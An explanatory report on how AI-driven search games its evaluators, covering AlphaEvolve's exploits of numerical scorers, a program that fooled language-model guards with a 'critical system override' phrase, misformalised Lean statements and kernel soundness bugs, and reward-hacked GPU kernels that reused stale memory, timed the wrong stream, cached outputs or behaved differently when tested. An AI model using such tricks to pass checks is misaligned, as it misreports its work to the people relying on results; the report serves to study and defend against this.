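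A score can have a high ρ without influencing the search. For example, a check that adds the same large bonus to every candidate never changes which one wins. The ratio can also become very large just because accuracy hardly varies, and an average over the whole run can hide a few rounds of strong pressure. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how often the second score changes which candidate the search selects, which measures its influence more directly.

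## Mathematical search: numerical scorers, exact checks and proof checkers

Mathematicians can score a candidate with a rough numerical estimate, an exact calculation or a program that checks a complete proof, so we can see in mathematics what a search gains and loses as its evaluator becomes stricter. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used numerical scores when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36.

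The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the set-up. In other runs, the search drifted towards trivial solutions that happened to be numerically stable.

### Checking only some of the points

Some of these exploits involved conditions such as "this function is positive everywhere". A numerical scorer can test only finitely many points. Suppose it tests x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and the candidate is

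g(x) = (x − 0.005)² − 0.000001.

This function is positive at every test point but negative at x = 0.005. Few randomly chosen functions would dip below zero only between test points, but a search will tend to find such functions if the dips improve the score.

A safety margin can close this loophole. If the slope of g is never steeper than L and the test points are h apart, every x lies within h/2 of a test point, so g(x) is at most Lh/2 below the value of g at that point. A scorer that requires g to exceed Lh/2 at every test point therefore never accepts a function that is negative somewhere in the tested range. However, it also rejects some good candidates. With the same test points on the range from 0 to 1, it would reject (x − 0.005)² + 0.000001, which is positive everywhere. With a finer grid, the scorer would accept more such functions but take longer to run.

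### Points almost on top of each other

Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Mathematicians had already found convex polygons in which every vertex has three.

In *math discovery at scale* (2025), Terence Tao, one of the researchers, describes their first attempt at the problem. Because computers round distances, the scorer treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve quickly placed many of the points in almost the same place.

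This works, for example, with a long, thin polygon that has eight vertices, four crowded together at each end. Each vertex is almost equally far from the four at the other end, so all eight pass. A stricter tolerance would hardly help, because the search could move the points at each end closer together.

The researchers replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded score. They scaled each polygon so that its greatest width was 1. For each vertex, the scorer sorted the distances to all the other vertices and picked the four consecutive distances with the smallest total gap. It took the largest ratio between any of the four and their mean, which is 1 if all four are equal and higher otherwise, and divided it by the square of the polygon's shortest side. The polygon's score was that of a single vertex, presumably the worst one.

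Four equal distances give a value of 100 if the shortest side is 0.1, and 10¹² if it is a millionth. The aim was presumably a low value, so crowding the points together no longer helped. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has at least three other vertices at the same distance from it, but none in which every vertex has four.

The new score helps guide the search, but it can't confirm a counterexample, so someone still has to check the result in another way. A real counterexample with a shortest side of 0.01 would get 10,000, while a near miss with a shortest side of 0.1 and distances 0.1% off would get about 100.

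### A language model inside the evaluator

In two side experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs query a language model. The first was a guessing game in which programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. For a small fee, a program could send a simple question to a model that had been given the answer. Testing one program took hundreds of calls, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model.

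The researchers had told the model never to reveal the function completely. But when a question was phrased the right way, the model would reply that deciding whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic was straightforward, which revealed the function. The best programs became faster at extracting such replies. The researchers then restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no". That helped, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, so the scores were noisy.

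The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. Behind the doors were prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind Door A. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before it opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards.

Within minutes, the search found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It earned only $83 on average, because the models couldn't reliably handle questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Later programs simplified the wording, which raised earnings to $94, and then began to manipulate the guards. The winning program told the guard that a "critical system override" required it to tell the truth, and earned $110 every time.

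That program would fail with guards who kept to their roles, because the liar would still lie. The evaluator first penalized a correct strategy, then gave full marks to an exploit. In evolutionary search, penalizing a correct candidate can push later candidates away from the solution and towards an exploit.

### What other mathematicians ran into

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians outside Google DeepMind who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One mathematician reported that AlphaEvolve had defined its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it.

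This exploit doesn't require editing the evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve can't do. When a Python program gets the length of an object, Python runs a function that belongs to the object. A candidate that returns its own kind of list can therefore also determine what length is reported. The evaluator is safe from this only if it first converts the output to plain data.

The AlphaEvolve team had collected common exploits and built an assistant that checked each set-up for them before the run. Bäuerle and colleagues call this "critique agent" effective against common exploits, but other exploits still often appeared during the search. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study doesn't report how many experiments produced exploits or how many would have without the critique agent, so the size of the agent's effect is unknown.

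Users dealt with the remaining exploits by starting short runs, looking at pictures of the results, fixing the scorer and starting again. They began runs of several days only after doing this.

A scorer can also be too strict to guide a search. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional planes) as possible, and the scorer gave AlphaEvolve no credit for coming close. A member of the team suggested partial credit, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They discussed a high penalty for each missed edge, which would still let the search pass through incomplete solutions. Such a search can use a score that gives partial credit, followed by an exact check at the end.

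### Exact arithmetic and its costs

Computers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and rounds off the rest, so 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3. Rational arithmetic avoids this by storing fractions such as 3/10 exactly, but it is slower. For one problem in analysis, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point scorer, which they call "leaky", and a more reliable one that used rational arithmetic.

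Interval arithmetic is a compromise that stores each number as a range certain to contain the true value, widening the range whenever it has to round. If the whole range is above zero, the number is positive. Interval arithmetic can't by itself show that two distances are equal, because distances with overlapping ranges may still differ slightly. Proving equality requires exact coordinates or a proof that an exact solution exists near the approximate one.

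The same issue arose with a problem about seven infinitely long cylinders of equal width that all touch one another. AlphaEvolve reduced the total squared error to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. An earlier team had already proved that such an arrangement exists, and Georgiev and colleagues think similar methods could turn the new numerical result into a proof. They had required the cylinders to touch within a limited region, because nearly parallel cylinders could otherwise have scored well because of rounding errors.

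When a shape moves, the scorer also has to check what happens between steps. The moving sofa problem is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the scorer cut away every part of the shape that left the corridor along the way. If the scorer had checked only the positions listed in the path, the sofa could have passed through a wall between two of them. Tao explains that the scorer therefore counted only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor at all times.

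AlphaEvolve then got within 0.02% of the known optimum. For a three-dimensional corridor with two turns, it found a sofa with an estimated volume of 1.84, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The strict scorer could guarantee only 1.81, still a clear improvement.

Requiring exact checks can also exclude good solutions. In a problem about points and lines, the researchers allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the scorer could tell exactly whether a point was on a line. But some arrangements of points and lines can't be drawn under these restrictions, so the search could never find them.

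### How a proof checker works

Even exact arithmetic can check only finitely many cases. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional grid with p points along each side. For primes p that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one construction has a size of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Tests on many primes make such a formula plausible, but only a proof covers every prime. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived a formula and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system, then rewrote the proof in Lean.

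Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel is a comparatively small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and rules of the logic. The generator can find the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, sets out a typical standard for accepting a proof. Lean's kernel must accept the proof, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out "sorry", a placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof, and an axiom that trusts the output of compiled code.

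A proof checker is sound if it accepts only statements that follow from its axioms. A sound checker accepts no wrong proof of the stated theorem, so its false positive rate is zero and the accuracy ceiling is 100% for any model that can find a proof. A weak model may need a very long search to find one.

The main drawback is that the kernel can't check a correct proof until someone has written it in Lean. The proof for Kakeya sets in four dimensions involved elliptic curves, which made it too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers had to check it by hand. Translating proofs into Lean can also take a lot of work. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system for translating research papers into Lean, and its translations of the seven main theorems in two papers came to about 27,000 lines.

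### How far search gets with a proof checker

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes what it calls the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. It dates the Lean proof, by a system called Aristotle, to January 2026.

In September 2026, OpenAI used such a search on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It published a Lean-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up" in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). If the evaluator had accepted even one wrong proof in a million, a search on that scale could easily have ended in a false success.

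The proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from the library and changed only technical details such as notation. So the agents had to prove a statement that other people had already written. Lean proofs of statements already in the library also confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure.

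*Formal Conjectures* also reports how various systems did on a fixed set of 100 statements. Half of the statements are research problems that have been solved, and half are easier supporting results.

| Model | Proved in one attempt without tools | Proved with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 26.5% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 66.0% (as part of AlphaProof Nexus) |

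With tools, the first three models could test proofs in Lean and revise them over several turns. AlphaProof Nexus combines Gemini with evolutionary search and AlphaProof. AlphaProof alone proved 43.1% of the problems with 1,000 search steps per problem and 48.7% with 16,000, so 16 times as much search added only 5.6 percentage points.

A later audit found that four statements in the set could not be proved as written. Even if all four are among Opus 5's 32 failures, the other 28 came from the model and its search. Faulty acceptances can't explain the failures, and a better evaluator could have added only a few points on this set.

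### Proving something other than what was meant

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. Google DeepMind graded 200 AI-generated solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". *LeanMarathon* says that a complete Lean proof closes this gap, but requiring one would expose invalid arguments and not valid proofs of an uninteresting version of the problem.

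*Formal Conjectures* defines a misformalisation as a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended one, and distinguishes three sources of error. The person who writes the Lean version may mistranslate a clear statement, the original may leave out something that readers take for granted, or the original may be wrong. Contributors have fixed 291 such errors in the library, most of them mistranslations.

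Writing a problem in Lean can expose a gap in its original statement, as happened with Erdős problem 978. The problem asks whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is obviously no if one such power divides every value of the polynomial. Repeated attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a revised statement that excludes this case and several others.

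A small slip can also change a problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) mentions that problem 56 is missing a hypothesis and that problem 480 has the condition m ≠ 0 instead of the intended n ≠ 0. It also mentions hypotheses that nothing can satisfy. A theorem with such a hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion, and its proof may take one line.

Two papers give different accounts of Aristotle's solution to Erdős problem 124. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* says that the system exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed the weakness until the system found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures* says that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof didn't use it. Both could be right, since a proof that doesn't use the extra hypothesis can still establish less than Erdős intended.

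The audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that didn't match the originals. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could turn a correct proof into a false success.

However, the misformalised share could be far higher than 3% among the open problems that an AI system solves, because a weakened problem is often easier. Suppose a library has 1,000 open problems, 30 of them weakened by mistake. If a search solves half of the weakened ones and 1% of the rest, it produces about 15 false successes and 10 real ones. Three in five "solved" problems would then be misformalised, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly.

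This fits the experience of the library's maintainers, who regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the whole collection. When they inspect the proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalisations, so they examine every solution to an open problem by hand. The search exploits errors in the statements, but it also helps people find and fix them.

Errors can also enter when a model translates an existing paper into Lean. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol translated almost the entire paper in eight days. On the second day, the translation exposed gaps in the proof that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But after the model had finished, a comparison with the paper showed that two parts of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make, so Lean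 had checked the proof of a weaker theorem.

A candidate can change what a statement means without changing its wording, as the program with its own list type did with length. In Lean, a submission could do this by redefining something the theorem refers to. Tools such as Comparator and SafeVerify guard against this, and *Formal Conjectures* combines them with the kernel and manual inspection.

### Bugs in the checker

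A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. A bug is especially serious if it lets the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from False, so someone who knows about the bug can get the checker to accept a proof of any statement.

In July 2026, people found two such bugs in Lean within a week. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit this bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already have faked a proof in simpler ways. Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest, was not affected.

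The second bug did affect Comparator. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof had no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean accepted it. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account of how this happened.

Lean lets users define new types of mathematical objects, which can contain other types with their own parameters. If a parameter didn't appear in any of the type's fields, the kernel dropped it without checking that it was valid, so an invalid expression there could lead to a proof of False. The definition had to go directly to the kernel, because Lean's ordinary input system would have caught the invalid expression.

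The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof contained an expression that got past both checkers. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

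On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The Lean developers posted a fix an hour later. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) advise anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda. A second checker helps most when it doesn't share the first one's bugs. Lean4Lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

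The case led to a wider search for faults. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, dated August 10, 2026, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five bugs affected Comparator users who did not also use an external checker.

In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported that Lean had marked an implausibly short proof of the theorem as correct. The security company found the flaw that allowed this while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts parts of a text.

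People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* One way to find such bugs is to prove that the checker is correct. Carneiro (2026) did this for parts of Lean's kernel in *Lean4Lean* and found a soundness bug in the process. The Lean Kernel Arena runs independent checkers on a shared set of tests, including proofs they should reject.

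These cases don't show how often false proofs occur, because people found them by looking for bugs or noticing an impossible result. The cluster in the summer of 2026 may partly reflect better AI tools for finding bugs. There are many more known misformalisations than known kernel bugs, and a search can exploit a misformalisation with an ordinary proof. To exploit the Collatz bug, a candidate had to bypass Lean's normal input checks, and a search loop can forbid that.

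## Search for faster code and better systems

An evaluator that scores speed has to run the candidate program, time it and compare its output with a correct one, whereas a proof checker only reads a finished proof. The candidate program often runs in the same process as the evaluator and shares its memory and settings.

The usual score is

speed-up = time the baseline takes / time the candidate takes,

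and it counts only if the candidate's output is correct. The score will be too high if the evaluator accepts wrong output, overlooks missing work or stops the clock too early. It will also be misleading if the baseline is needlessly slow.

Skipped work is a particular problem in a search for faster code because the search rewards it directly. In the cap set search, a program that skipped a step gained nothing unless it produced a larger set. When the score is speed, every skipped step saves time, so a program can raise its score by skipping any work that the checks don't cover. Hardware limits how fast a program can do a given amount of work, but a program that does almost none of it can seem 100 times as fast and outrank every correct candidate.

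The evaluator usually also has to allow small differences from the baseline's output. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so a correct program may differ in the last digits. If all the correct values are close to zero, a program that returns only zeros may pass.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the computing for AI. A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which calls ready-made kernels. A kernel written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, for a particular operation can be faster.

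In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and evolutionary search to speed them up. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer* described the accompanying archive of kernels as "verified".

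Outside programmers tried to reproduce the speed-ups and failed. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user had examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the correctness check. Sakana confirmed this within days. It said that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code and other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had since made the evaluator more robust.

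GPU programs often reserve memory for their output without clearing it. If the evaluator has just computed the correct answer and released that memory, the candidate kernel may receive the same memory with the answer still in it. A kernel that writes little or nothing then passes the check and runs extremely fast. Something like this seems to have happened here, because outside programmers found kernels reusing memory that held earlier results.

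Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results suggested the real gain was closer to 10–100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a set of PyTorch operations to speed up. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out tasks with known flaws. They also published two kernels that they describe as cheating, though neither had tampered with the evaluator.

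The first kernel was 51 times as fast as its PyTorch baseline. The task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on the diagonal. This only requires multiplying each row by one number. The kernel used this shortcut, but the baseline didn't. The kernel does the task on the tested input, so its high score comes from the inefficient baseline. However, if the width of the matrix isn't a multiple of 128, the kernel can write zeros over part of the next row. KernelBench couldn't catch this error because it tested each task on only one input configuration.

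The second kernel was 124 times as fast. One step of its task was a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Here the list had only one entry, so its share was always 1, and the kernel used that value instead of calculating it. As with the misformalised Erdős problems, the task as written was much easier than its author had intended.

If 3.13 is the arithmetic mean of 200 speed-ups, these two kernels alone add almost 0.9 to it. But the drop to 1.49 reflects more than exploits. Lange and colleagues excluded nearly half of the tasks, most of them because a language model had judged the baseline inefficient. Even a correct kernel can show a misleadingly large speed-up over an inefficient baseline.

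*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports an outside check of Sakana's original archive on 59 KernelBench problems. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and had a language model review its code. If the model rejected the kernel, they moved on to the next fastest. They found an acceptable kernel for 52 problems. By Sakana's timings, these kernels were on average 1.13 times as fast as PyTorch, which is near the bottom of Ha's range. The researchers estimated that the hardware would allow an average speed-up of at most about 7.5 times on the same problems.

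The review rejected 398 of the 450 kernels it covered. Many of the rejections may come from the five problems on which every kernel failed, and some of the rejected kernels had only called PyTorch's own functions, so the total doesn't mean that most of the fastest kernels were exploits.

### What kernel evaluators measured wrongly

Since then, several teams have trained language models to write kernels, using speed as a reward, and have published the exploits they found. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) traces such exploits to testing kernels outside the software that will use them.

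In some cases, the evaluator timed the wrong thing. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once. KernelBench started and stopped its clock on the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes generated code that created extra streams and did its work there. The clock correctly timed the main stream, but not the work still running on the others.

Another exploit in *CUDA-L1*, which GitHub users noticed first, relied on the evaluator timing the code before checking its output. The candidate returned an object that delayed its computation until another program needed the values. The evaluator stopped the clock when it received the object, and the computation ran later, during the comparison with the correct answer. The time and the output were both accurate, but the time didn't include the work of producing the output. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the same trick.

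Evaluators usually time a kernel over many runs and average the timings, because a single measurement is noisy. This let some candidates store the output of one run and return it on later calls, so the evaluator timed a lookup instead of the computation. In *CUDA-L1*, candidates looked up stored outputs by the input's memory address rather than its values. In *SOL-ExecBench*, some candidates computed the answer until they had passed the correctness check once, then skipped the computation.

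A candidate can also behave differently under different conditions, like Ofria's organisms that recognised the test environment. PyTorch models have a setting that shows whether they are in training mode. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes code that read this setting and skipped its own kernel in one of the two modes. This inflated the measured speed-up.

In other cases, the time and the output were both right, but the model hadn't written a useful kernel. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that copied the PyTorch baseline and earned the reward for a correct answer with a speed-up of 1.0. The model also wrapped broken kernels in code that switched to PyTorch whenever they failed, so the evaluator credited the kernels with PyTorch's output.

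*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six such tricks. One candidate did all the computation in PyTorch and then passed the result through a kernel that only copied it. Others ran a kernel and ignored its output, or defined one and never called it. An evaluator that only checks whether the code contains a custom kernel will accept all of these.

Whether calling PyTorch is an exploit depends on the task, as with the robot's jammed gripper. A user who only wants fast code has no reason to object, but a team that wants to train a model to write kernels does.

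*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes similar behaviour on GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software faster. Some models exploited the test infrastructure or overfitted to the tests, although the tasks were realistic and had genuine solutions.

### How much exploits inflate the result

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* also measures how far exploits distort a search. Three OpenAI models made 40 attempts at each of the 59 problems. Afterwards, the researchers removed every attempt that ran faster than the hardware allows, that used only PyTorch's functions, or that a language model judged to be an exploit. They then took the fastest remaining kernel for each problem.

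In the most distorted set-up, GPT-5.2's average speed-up was 2.85 after this review and would have been 5.34 without it. The researchers removed 306 of about 2,360 attempts, or 13%. These attempts had a disproportionate effect because only the fastest kernel for each problem counts.

Some of the removed kernels ignored their input and returned a stored output. Others replaced a complicated function with a straight line or a constant that fitted the benchmark's inputs. Others computed part of the output and filled the rest with zeros. Once one attempt contained an exploit, later attempts on the same problem tended to inherit it.

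Stored outputs were common with GPT-5.2 (104 to 139 cases per set-up) and rare with the two weaker models. But GPT-5.2 also wrote better kernels. In the same set-up, the average speed-up after the review was 1.27 for GPT-5-mini, 1.69 for GPT-5 and 2.85 for GPT-5.2. Using the stronger model therefore increased both the real gain and the share of the reported gain that was false.

For GPT-5-mini, much of the inflation came from programs that called PyTorch. Counting these programs would have raised its average from 1.27 to 2.28. They were correct and fast, but the researchers wanted new kernels. When the researchers added instructions against PyTorch-only solutions and exploits, PyTorch-only attempts in this set-up fell from 345 to 51, while exploits rose from 50 to 95. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the rise could be due to chance.

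### A scheduler that left out 297 transactions

Exploits can also determine which search method looks best. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) tested three evolutionary methods, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, with GPT-5 mini as the generator. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, for a total of 600 runs of 200 rounds each.

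Two of the tasks were mathematical. One was to pack circles into a square, and the other, the Heilbronn problem, was to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks came from computer systems. They were to schedule requests to language models (PRISM), plan cheap ways to send data to several places (Cloudcast), and schedule 300 transactions for high throughput. For comparison, the researchers had the model write 8,000 independent programs per task from the task description alone.

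On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling, but the winning program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. The scorer rewarded throughput and accepted incomplete schedules.

Oved and colleagues reran the leading programs and counted only those that scheduled every transaction. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02. EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had scheduled every transaction, so it moved from last place to slightly ahead of the other two.

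The exploit had won in only 3 of the 120 runs on this task. A researcher who looked at a few typical runs would probably have missed it. But people who use evolutionary search usually keep the best program from all their runs. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit that outscores everything else, the probability that the best of 40 runs is an exploit is 1 − 0.975^40, or about 64%.

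The exploit also spread within a run. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. AdaEvolve had found the exploit after using little of its budget, so a smaller budget wouldn't have prevented it from getting the top score.

The other two systems tasks also had faulty scorers, while the mathematical tasks served as controls.

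| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 after the audit |
| Cloudcast | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstated its own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 after the audit |
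| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a check had already excluded these programs |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

PRISM had by far the most failures. Without the check, the best program from each of the three methods would have been an exploit. The logs recorded how many requests each program had served, so the researchers could exclude the exploits without rerunning anything.

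The false prices on Cloudcast were harder to detect. The simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data the candidate submitted, not from the network in the task, so a candidate that submitted lower prices got a lower cost. Its plan delivered all the data, and running it again produced the same false cost. The researchers discovered the error only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

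On the two mathematical tasks, the evaluator checked the finished object, so it didn't need to rely on what the candidate reported. For the Heilbronn problem, for example, the evaluator rejected any result with a point outside the triangle.

The exploits also depended on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedulers they checked had scheduled every transaction, though three winners on Cloudcast misstated their prices. If Gemini had been as likely as GPT-5 mini to find the scheduling exploit, the chance of seeing no cases of it in 118 runs would have been about 5%. This is some evidence that Gemini was less likely to find it, but the scorer still had the flaw.

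### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

Oved and colleagues had originally asked whether evolutionary search justifies the extra computation it uses. Comparisons usually let evolutionary search and independent sampling generate the same number of programs, but evolutionary prompts are longer because they include earlier programs. With GPT-5 mini, each evolutionary candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), while each independent one used 4,000 to 6,000. Independent sampling therefore gets about six times as many attempts for the same number of tokens.

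The table shows evolutionary search's lead, with exploits removed, when both approaches had the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | Not tested |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | Not tested |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | Not tested | 53% to 59% |
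| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | Not tested | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | About 0% | Not tested | 6% to 15% |

How much evolutionary search helps depends on both the task and the model. With GPT-5 mini, it had a large lead only on the Heilbronn problem, where small changes to a good solution kept improving it. With Gemini, it had a clear lead on nearly every systems task.

The comparison may also be unfair to evolutionary search. The comparison ended where the independent samples ran out, and by then evolutionary search had used only about a fifth of its logged data. Evolutionary search's scores were still rising, while sampling's scores had almost levelled off on most tasks.

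The faulty scorer made a much bigger difference than the cost of tokens, which Oved and colleagues emphasise. With GPT-5 mini, comparing at equal tokens instead of equal numbers of programs reduced evolution's average lead from 9% to 7%. On transaction scheduling, exploiting the scorer had given AdaEvolve a lead of 406%.

### A cache policy that discarded nothing

A search can find the same loophole twice. A language model's key-value (KV) cache stores data about every token the model has read, and when the text is long it can take up as much memory as the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that decide which tokens to discard. Each candidate rule scored every token and was supposed to keep only the k highest-scoring ones. The evaluator then measured how well a Llama model with the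 reduced cache did on RULER, a set of long-text tasks.

In one series of experiments, two of the four runs each produced a winning program that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark. Both programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache, but their scores nearly matched the 95.7 that the model scored with nothing discarded. The researchers found this suspicious, and when they checked which tokens the programs had kept, they saw that neither program had discarded any.

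The cause was a five-character edit. The original code rearranged the tokens so that the k best came last, then selected the last k with the expression "[-k:]". The language model had deleted that expression, so the function returned every token. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens the function returned.

With the characters restored, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the best rule the researchers found in the project. The first was about as good as existing methods and the second was very poor, but the exploit had given both the same score, so the scores could not show which was better during the search.

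Poudel and colleagues added a check that a program keeps exactly the required number of tokens. They also made a new version of the starting program, with the selection step outside the code that the model was supposed to edit. They then started three longer runs, but only one finished.

That run seemed to go well at first. By round 1,073, the model had found a rule that scored 90.7 when discarding 83% of the cache, close to the 91.2 of the best known rule. By round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had displaced that rule. In that program, the model had rewritten the selection step and again removed "[-k:]". Comments in the code marked this step as fixed, but the prompt didn't mention the restriction and the software that applied the edits didn't enforce it.

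The new token-count check should have rejected this program too, but Poudel and colleagues attribute both incidents to a requirement that the evaluator didn't enforce. The long run therefore apparently started without the check. The search did not keep the genuine rule, and the researchers had to go back to round 1,073 for their result.

Neither incident requires a generator that understands the evaluator, since deleting five characters is an easy mistake. The random changes in evolutionary computation don't require that understanding either.

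### How common exploits are

The rates in these audits are hard to compare because they measure different things. Oved and colleagues counted runs whose best program failed a check. With GPT-5 mini, they found between 0 and 22 such runs out of 120, depending on the task. The 13% in the kernel study is a share of attempts, and it includes some that only called PyTorch.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. Frontier models that had seen only the task description could exploit 323 of the tasks, or 16%. This figure measures the share of tasks with a flaw those models could use, not how often an agent trying to do the task would end up with an exploit.

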